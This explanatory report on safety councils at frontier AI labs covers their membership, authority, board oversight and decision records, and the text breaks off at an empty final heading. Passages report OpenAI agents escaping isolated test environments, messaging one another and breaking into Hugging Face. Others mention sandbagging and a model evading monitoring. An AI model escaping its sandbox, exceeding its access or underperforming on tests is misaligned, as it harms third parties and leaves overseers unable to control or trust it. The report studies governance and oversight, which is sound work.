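# Safety councils inside frontier AI labs: membership, authority and the evidence they keep

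## What a safety council is and where it sits in a frontier lab

A safety council is a group of staff from several departments of a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The council reviews evidence about a model's risks, then advises on, or decides, whether the lab may train the model further, use it internally or release it. Its name varies by company, and OpenAI calls its council the Safety Advisory Group. A council usually works under a safety framework, the company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

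The typical case arises when a model is nearly ready and tests suggest that it can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems with little human help. Somebody then has to combine what several groups know. Researchers know what the tests found and how thoroughly they tested the model. Security engineers know how easily an outsider could steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Lawyers know what the company owes to regulators, and the product team knows who would get access and on what terms.

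OpenAI had this problem in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), posted on 7 August, describes internal tests over a few days that pointed to large gains in coding and cybersecurity. The night before the post, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. It did not claim to have shown that Astra had them. Much of a council's value probably lies in cases like this one, where test results are inconclusive and the company still has to act.

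### From evaluation to decision

The reasoning starts with evaluation and moves through capability threshold, safeguards and residual risk to a decision. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets out each step, and its cybersecurity rules are a good example.

OpenAI runs automated evaluations, which test what a model can do, on every model the framework covers. If the council wants more evidence, "deep dives" follow, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. To draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, testers use its strongest settings and the best supporting software they have. They also test a variant that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to elicit a model's abilities.

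A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

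The automated tests measure only proxies for these abilities. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group then judges the evidence as a whole, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal compliance, cautions that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. OpenAI also reports there that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This errs on the side of caution, but it means applying safeguards that some models may not need.

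A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI's process calls for specific safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a required level of performance. To guard against malicious users, the company can monitor usage, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or give access only to trusted customers. Safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own, include requiring human approval of its actions and limiting its internet access.

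Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It is the hardest step to measure because it requires estimating how likely and how large the harm would be in actual use. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". The council also considers the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already deployed, so the same model could look more acceptable if those companies have been careless.

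The council receives this material in a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the routes to harm, the evidence on each safeguard and an assessment of residual risk. These reports form the core of the evidence file, which is the material the council receives for one decision. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

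Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows the same steps on a different schedule. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. Each Risk Report must explain whether the models' benefits justify the remaining risks. OpenAI's list of what its council weighs when judging safeguards does not include benefits. Anthropic's question is broader and probably harder for an outsider to check, because two honest reviewers can agree on the danger and still disagree about the benefits.

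### Training, internal deployment and public release

A company can make this decision while training a model, before its staff start using it, or before releasing it to the public. The evidence and the available remedies differ at each stage.

During training, the main question is whether the model is dangerous even inside the lab. OpenAI requires security controls during development for a model at the High level, and safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whatever its release plans. For Critical cyber capability, version 2 of its framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, Constantin (2026),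 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite was under way and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. As far as the published framework shows, OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard when it could no longer rule out that it had a Critical model.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems. It attracts less attention than a product launch, though an internal model may have fewer restrictions and be closer to sensitive assets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) even if they are only used inside the company. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High cyber level. The Frontier Governance Framework is narrower and covers internal use only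 in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

Anthropic's rule for internal models gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analyzed in public. The next Risk Report must also discuss how Anthropic decided to deploy such a model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Staff could therefore be using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads the analysis.

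The council has the fullest evidence before public release, which is also when the company has the most to lose from delay. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives a rough measure of how companies treat the different stages. It compares twelve company policies as of December 2025 and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI have only the deployment condition, while Magic and NVIDIA have only the development condition.

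OpenAI has since divided its own safeguards in a similar way. On 18 November 2026 it published separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI built a mechanism to stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A council's approval of training under these conditions does not cover internal use, where the model may need the connections that the training rules forbid.

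### The council, the executive and the board

The safety council is the lowest of three layers. Above it is an executive who makes the decision. In some companies, this layer includes an accountable officer, a named executive personally responsible for applying the safety policy. At the top, the board of directors oversees management, often through a safety committee. Companies differ in who at each layer may advise, approve, delay, stop or overrule.

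OpenAI separates all three layers fairly clearly. The Safety Advisory Group, which is the council, reviews the reports and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI's original design gave the testing to a separate Preparedness team, which reports to the council. Because the council does not do the testing itself, it has some distance from the evidence but depends on what the testers chose to run.

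The Risk Report and governance sections of Anthropic's policy name no standing staff council to fill the lowest layer. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is Anthropic's accountable officer, decide. They share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board. The directors can therefore read the staff's objections as well as the conclusion. But the process doesn't include a collective finding by a fixed group, which a reader could later compare with the decision.

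The table shows where five companies fit in these layers. The policies and levels for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company and policy | Capability levels | Safety council | Who decides | Board-level oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High, Critical | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Safety and Security Committee |
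| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Four thresholds, by type of threat | None named in the Risk Report and governance sections; expert drafting and staff feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
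| Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high, critical | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high, critical | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

A "Not checked" entry is not evidence either way. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve policies, including these three, so the entry does not suggest that the company lacks the body or conceals it.

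A council's name can also be misleading. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a "Frontier Risk Council", which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group that would bring in experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners to work with the company's teams. This panel of specialists was planned as a separate body from the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews each covered deployment.

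### From voluntary policy to legal duty

The arrangement is recent. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, following an idea METR had introduced that year. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of the Preparedness Framework, which created the Safety Advisory Group as a "cross-functional advisory body".

That early version tied decisions to a scorecard. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. Version 2 dropped the lower grades and stopped scoring risk by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. The council instead assesses each safeguard and judges whether they are sufficient together. This is likely a better way to think about risk, but it gives outsiders less to check,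 because comparing a score with a limit is easier than testing a judgment of sufficiency.

Governments encouraged the other companies to adopt frameworks of this kind. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. OpenAI formed its board committee that same month and gave it authority to delay a release, according to the company's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

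The promises then began to turn into law. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules partly to these voluntary documents. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies responded by writing a second set of documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, while keeping its voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's council now has two definitions of disaster. The Frontier Governance Framework covers, among other things, a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths.

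On 24 February 2026, as the law was becoming firmer, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It made the change in version 3.0 of its policy, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful rivals in the lead. METR's count of halting conditions predates this change and uses version 2.2. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, at first viewed the update negatively but came to see it more favorably, because the old commitment had always contained an escape clause and the new Risk Reports disclose more. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

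That objection applies to any council whose members work for the company they judge, and it is the main reason to keep records from the first meeting. If a released model later helps someone carry out a serious attack, the tests may have missed the model's ability to do so, the council may have known of it and relied on a safeguard that failed, or an executive may have released the model against the council's advice. These failures look the same from outside but need very different remedies. Only evidence from the time of the decision can show which one occurred, because people's later accounts are less reliable once they have reputations to protect.

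The rules also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a decision record, the written account of what the company decided and why, is of little use unless it names the version in force at the time. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its council and the council's decisions and reasoning. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undo that justification. A reviewer who has those conditions can check whether any occurred and whether the company then reopened the decision.

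## Choosing the members

A safety council can consider only what its members know or think to ask about. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how easily knowledge can stay in separate parts of a company. OpenAI's models, running as agents in cybersecurity tests, escaped their isolated test environments and in July broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy advocates critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, gives a timeline. In May a team noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not see why it mattered. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

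A council whose members never hear about crashed servers would have had no reason to ask about this, though a better-chosen one might have missed it too.

### What each seat contributes

OpenAI does not reserve seats on its Safety Advisory Group for particular departments. A new council needs at least five kinds of knowledge, though in a small company one person may have two of them.

The member from research and evaluation knows how the tests were run and how far the results can be trusted. A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers used poor tools, or that the model held back. OpenAI calls this last case "sandbagging" and proposes using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability if testers cannot overcome it. This member has to explain what the model could do that the tests would have missed. Evaluators tend to trust their own methods, and researchers usually want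 to keep training, so people who can follow the technical argument need to question this member.

Engineers know the system around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models inside restricted environments and virtual machines. The engineer's job on the council is to check whether such controls are running on the system that staff will use. OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A report can describe a monitor accurately and still mislead the council if nobody has switched it on. Engineers are biased toward treating strange behavior as a fault to repair so that work can resume. From outside, OpenAI's response to the server crash looks like an example.

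The security member knows who could steal the model or abuse access to it, including the company's own staff. For models at the High level, OpenAI limits access by job and requires regular audits of that access. The security member should be able to explain what would stop a determined thief and how the company would notice a theft. People in this role think mostly about intruders, so they may underrate harm from a product that works as designed. They also tend to favor secrecy, which can leave too few people able to examine the evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board safety committee, said in an Associated Press interview (Fortune, 2025) that his panel deals with the whole range of safety and security issues. The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that damages people's mental health, a problem on which a security engineer would have little to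 contribute.

A lawyer has to tell the council what the company has promised, to whom, and whether the proposed decision would keep those promises. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to outside testing in some circumstances, while the Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, so the firmer promise in the Preparedness Framework has less legal force. The lawyer's bias toward limiting the company's liability can lead to narrower promises, less detailed notes, and discussions routed through counsel so that they fall under attorney-client privilege, the protection for confidential legal advice. It can also turn a discussion about whether a release is safe into one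 about whether it is lawful.

Operations and product staff know who will get the model, with which features, and how many people will watch for misuse. OpenAI requires a new review if a change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable. Product managers are likely to learn of such a change first, so the council depends on them to raise it. Operations staff can also check whether a safeguard works at the planned scale. OpenAI's suggested measures include how quickly human monitoring teams respond and how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The member from this group has the strongest bias toward the launch date, but without that member the council could approve conditions that nobody can carry out. A sensible compromise is to let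 the product member present evidence and answer questions without voting on the release.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes final decisions for the group as needed, and OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The framework doesn't specify the number of members, a quorum or a procedure for removing a member.

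The executive who receives the advice therefore also picks the advisers. One-year terms bring in new people, which is OpenAI's stated reason for them, while reappointment preserves experience. But the executive can also decline to reappoint a member who often recommends delay, without giving a reason. There's no public sign that OpenAI has used the rule this way, though a member could still worry about it before writing a dissent.

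In April 2025 the group took on a larger role. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months. The spokesperson said that in practice she led the governance work, including judgments about which safeguards were necessary.

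The change coincided with turnover in OpenAI's testing team, Preparedness. Its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had lost the job in July 2024. Authority was apparently moving from the head of Preparedness to the chair of the committee, and continuity now depended more on her.

The newsletter Obsolete noted that the new framework did not identify the group's members. One unnamed former employee told the newsletter that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A published list of members and their responsibilities would help with that problem. If Agarwal's term lasted one year, it ended around February 2026 unless leadership renewed it, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce a successor. The framework rewrite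 that Constantin reported may also change the appointment rules.

### OpenAI's board committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee began with both directors and staff. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, its nine members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of the main safety and security departments. The table lists the changes announced since then.

| Date | Directors | Staff |
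|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman | Aleksander Mądry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security), Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist) |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | No announced change |
| 16 September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None listed |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | None announced |

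The original committee had plenty of expertise but very little independence. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes, and its own members ran several of them. In September 2024 the company turned the committee into an independent board committee. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the chief executive had left it, and an OpenAI spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete why.

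OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) introduced Kolter as director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. None of the four worked at OpenAI, which made them more independent, but they also knew less about the company and would depend on it for information. OpenAI promised them briefings from its leadership and regular contact with its safety and security teams.

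Keeping the staff members would not have guaranteed continuity. Of the original staff members, only Knight and Pachocki still held the same or similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025, according to Obsolete. A council that wants a particular kind of knowledge should tie the seat to a job, such as head of security, so that whoever next holds the job automatically takes the seat.

Kolter's position also distances him from the business. OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the committee belongs to the foundation and that Kolter, its chair, sits only on the foundation's board. Most other directors sit on both boards. Under the October 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had a year to appoint at least one more director who would serve only on the foundation's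 board.

Christiano appears to fill that place. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that he would join its board and the committee, and attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. If nobody else has left, the committee now has five members, two of them AI researchers.

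In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which he called a subjective belief and not the output of a model. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. His appointment is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept a critic as an overseer, but weaker evidence that the committee will act differently, since he is only one member.

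### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind divides the work between two internal councils. The company named Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, as co-chairs of its Responsibility and Safety Council in an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led a separate AGI Safety Council for risks from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

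This arrangement provides a forum for discussing long-term risks without having to cover every other ethical question about a product. But a model that can run cyberattacks by itself could concern both councils, and each might assume that the other has examined it. Co-chairs from different departments can check each other, but all three of these leaders are senior figures in the company whose projects they review.

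Less is public about the other two companies. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 describes a review by experts from several disciplines, and xAI's draft framework from the same month proposed a designated "risk owner" for each main area of risk. Neither document lists the people involved, so outsiders can learn something about how the companies intended to divide the work but cannot assess whether the right people are doing it.

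### A committee or a named officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

If one named officer is responsible, staff know whom to warn, and a director or regulator knows whom to question when something goes wrong. One person can also act faster than a group and, if they stay in the job, can remember why an earlier release came with certain conditions. Committee members can more easily assume that somebody else checked the difficult part.

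No officer can be an expert in virology, network security and the use of safeguards at scale, so the outcome depends heavily on who prepares the papers. At Anthropic, staff supply much of the missing expertise by drafting and criticizing the papers. An officer who is also a founder and a senior scientist brings a researcher's biases and a large personal interest in the company's success.

On a committee, the security member can hear the product member describe the planned launch and object immediately. It's also harder for an executive to claim afterwards that nobody gave a warning. But committees can reach a compromise that hides a lone objection, particularly if the members all report to the person who wants the release.

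OpenAI's council is closer to the officer model than its name suggests, because the chair can make the final decision for the group. Too little is public about individual decisions at either company to compare the two models by their results. A new lab would probably do best to use both. A fixed council would sign a finding that names any dissenters, and an accountable officer would then sign the decision. This adds a step before each launch, but it keeps the experts' conclusions separate from the company's decision.

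### Rules for appointing and replacing members

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices a company faces: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. The paper offers options rather than a single template, which seems right given how little evidence there is on which boards work. It covers ethics boards in general, but a safety council involves the same choices.

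A council with one member for each of the five kinds of knowledge, plus a chair, has six members. A much larger group is hard to assemble at short notice and gives each person more reason to leave the reading to someone else. A group of three can meet within an hour, but it may lose all its knowledge of a subject if it loses one member. Six to nine members is reasonable for a large lab, with specialists attending when a decision concerns their field.

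The chair should not run the team that built the model or the business that will sell it. This matters most under rules like OpenAI's, where the chair can settle a disagreement alone. The board safety committee could protect the chair and the other members by confirming the chief executive's appointments and requiring a written reason for any removal or any decision not to renew a term. Staggered terms of two or three years would keep more experience than one-year terms and still bring in new people.

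Pay can undermine all of these protections. A member whose bonus depends on a launch has a direct reason to approve it, but a lab can easily stop tying council members' bonuses to launches. Shares are harder to remove because most senior employees of a startup own some. The pressure grows when a company prepares to go public, as OpenAI reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The lab can at least record each member's holdings with the board committee and keep launch targets out of members' performance reviews. Adding an outside member without shares would also help.

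Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Christiano's appointment shows why a recusal rule has to cover every role a person holds. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, which protects the government's work from his ties to OpenAI. The announcement gives no corresponding rule for his work on OpenAI's committee, where he might have to weigh a finding by his government colleagues.

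Business relationships create similar conflicts. Not For Private Gain reports that two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This matters even if neither joins the safety committee, because the full board may reverse a safety decision. A customer may have good reasons to want a safe product, so the relationship doesn't show that a director will favor a release. The director should still disclose it and abstain from decisions that would affect their company's access to a model.

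A staff council member who designed a safeguard should explain it but not vote on whether it is adequate. In a small lab, strict recusal could leave too few members to vote, so each member needs a deputy. OpenAI lets its council fast-track an urgent report, but its framework does not provide for deputies. A deputy who first sees the evidence during an emergency will add little, so deputies should receive the same papers as members and attend some ordinary meetings.

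Outside members can speak more freely because their careers don't depend on the company. But they might leak information, they take longer to learn how the lab works, and they can become the center of a dispute. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one of its members. Vetting members carefully and consulting staff might have prevented this. OpenAI takes a more limited approach. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion on its evidence, but it can choose not to when their opinion would be least welcome. A better rule would require an outside opinion whenever a model approaches the highest capability threshold.

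Internal auditors should not sit on the council, because an auditor who voted on a release would later have to audit that vote. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues for an audit team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works.

### The staff behind the members

A well-qualified member with no time or help will mostly read what management sends. Not For Private Gain makes this its main criticism of OpenAI's board committee. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation had dedicated staff to support its oversight of the company. The foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had not yet appointed a chief executive.

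The restructuring agreements require the company to provide the foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the company does AI research and ensures safety, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI does not see oversight as the foundation's job, but that may read too much into an answer to a question about research staff. The committee may have help that isn't publicly known, since OpenAI has not published the agreement under which the company provides support. The committee does have access to OpenAI's safety teams, but those employees work for the company it oversees, so they cannot fully replace analysts of its own.

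Staffing matters just as much for the council below the board. In July 2026, days before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a restructuring that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Combining the teams may bring safety staff into projects earlier, but it also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the people who may recommend slowing it.

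A sharper dispute followed in August over a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told her publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

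Neither side disputes that senior people within existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. The reported change may therefore have been smaller than the word "disbanded" implies, or the company may have finished dividing the work among teams, a process that began earlier. The public evidence does not settle whether a distinct team still exists.

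Whether somebody combines the findings matters more to the council. OpenAI's framework gives a reason to worry about dividing the work by subject. A model with strong cyber skills that can also work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and a biology specialist could each write an accurate report and miss this. Jain may be combining their work, as the reporting line suggests, but a head of safety has many other duties. A council should have at least one analyst whose only job is to look for interactions between the reports, and a secretary who keeps the papers in order and follows up on unanswered questions.

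### Signs of a badly composed council

Outsiders rarely see a council at work, but they can learn a good deal from published policies, job announcements and company reports. Any warning sign in these sources may have an innocent explanation, so several together are stronger evidence than one.

- The company publishes the council's name but not its chair, its size or the departments its members come from. Security may justify withholding some names, but it's hard to see how it would justify withholding all the roles.
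- One executive appoints the members, decides whether to renew their terms and then accepts or rejects their advice, with no confirmation by the board.
- Most members report to the same person, especially if that person is also responsible for launching models or advancing research.
- Safety posts change hands quickly or stay with interim heads. Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the job within about a year, long enough for a council to lose track of why it had set earlier conditions.
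- Directors or council members have business ties to the company, and it publishes no rule on when they must step aside.
- The company describes its support for oversight in general terms and gives no number of staff. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for its board committee, so that readers can follow them from year to year.
- The published reasons for a release discuss test scores in detail but don't explain who will operate the safeguards after launch. This may mean that the council has plenty of researchers and nobody from operations, or that the operations member did not get a hearing.

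## Setting the council's authority

Even a well-chosen council needs to know what happens when it says no. That depends on the company's decision rights, the rules on who may advise, approve, delay, stop or overrule. Companies often describe these rights as "oversight", which can mean anything from reading a monthly report to cancelling a release. The document that sets up the council, its charter, should use narrower terms. The sample wording below is only one way to write each power.

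| Power | What the holder can do | How a charter could put it |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | See the evidence and the decision, and ask questions | "The committee shall receive the evidence file five working days before any release." |
| Advise | Give a finding that the decision-maker must consider but may reject | "The chief executive shall wait for the council's written advice, and shall answer it in writing." |
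| Approve | Withhold consent, without which nothing happens | "No release may proceed without the council's signed approval." |
| Delay | Hold up a decision for a set time or until someone meets a condition | "The council may postpone a release for up to 14 days, and may renew the delay once." |
| Stop | End work that is already running, or withdraw a released model | "Any member may order a running job to stop. Only the full council may let it restart." |
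| Require safeguards | Make permission depend on specific measures | "The council may set conditions. Permission lapses if the company does not meet them." |

A release that needs the council's approval waits until the council gives it, while a release the council can only delay goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. The power to approve is therefore formally stronger, but a council that holds up launches because it lacks staff will soon come under pressure to sign papers it hasn't read. The power to delay involves less routine work, but it is useless if the council hears about a launch too late.

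Timing matters for the weaker powers as well. Directors who learn of a release afterwards can question or even dismiss the executive, but they cannot prevent the release. Advice has little force if the executive doesn't have to wait for it. A council will probably use its power to set conditions most, since many disagreements are about how to release a model rather than whether to. Conditions tend to fail after the meeting, when nobody checks that the company has met them.

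### OpenAI's decision path

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is the newest published version. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, much of which dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November, when it described its safeguards for each stage of a model's development.

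Version 2 lets the Safety Advisory Group make several decisions itself. The group approves the threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. In doubtful cases, it has the final say on whether the framework covers a model. It also judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it can ask for deeper testing first. Through these decisions, the group determines which models need extra safeguards.

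The group only advises on releases, and the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule makes sense in an emergency, because a divided or absent group should not prevent the company from shutting down a dangerous model. But the rule is not limited to emergencies, so it would also let an executive release a model before the group had finished its review. A safer rule would let leadership act alone only to reduce a risk, for example by withdrawing a model or limiting who can use it.

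Leadership may reject the group's recommendations, but public summaries can make the group sound more powerful than it is. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes recommendations that range from "approving deployment" to requesting stronger protections, which a reader could mistake for a power of approval. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating severe risks. This discourages needless delay, but it may also make a member who wants to hold back a whole release feel they need a stronger case than one who wants a small repair.

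The November 2026 post leaves the group's current role less certain. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release, but the post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2, the group receives a report on every covered model. The word "may" could refer only to smaller decisions that don't need the whole group. If it also applies when staff begin using a frontier model, the group has lost some of its role. The rewritten framework should make clear which is meant.

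Version 2 lets the board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the executive, follow the process, review decisions and demand reports. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The text sets no deadline for informing the committee, so its members could in principle learn of a decision after it had taken effect. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported a stronger power that did not come from version 2. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, the company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

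Most of these rights come from a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the group's responsibility for threat models, thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards. An executive who bypassed the group might therefore breach the voluntary policy without breaching the framework, which California can enforce.

### What the attorneys general added

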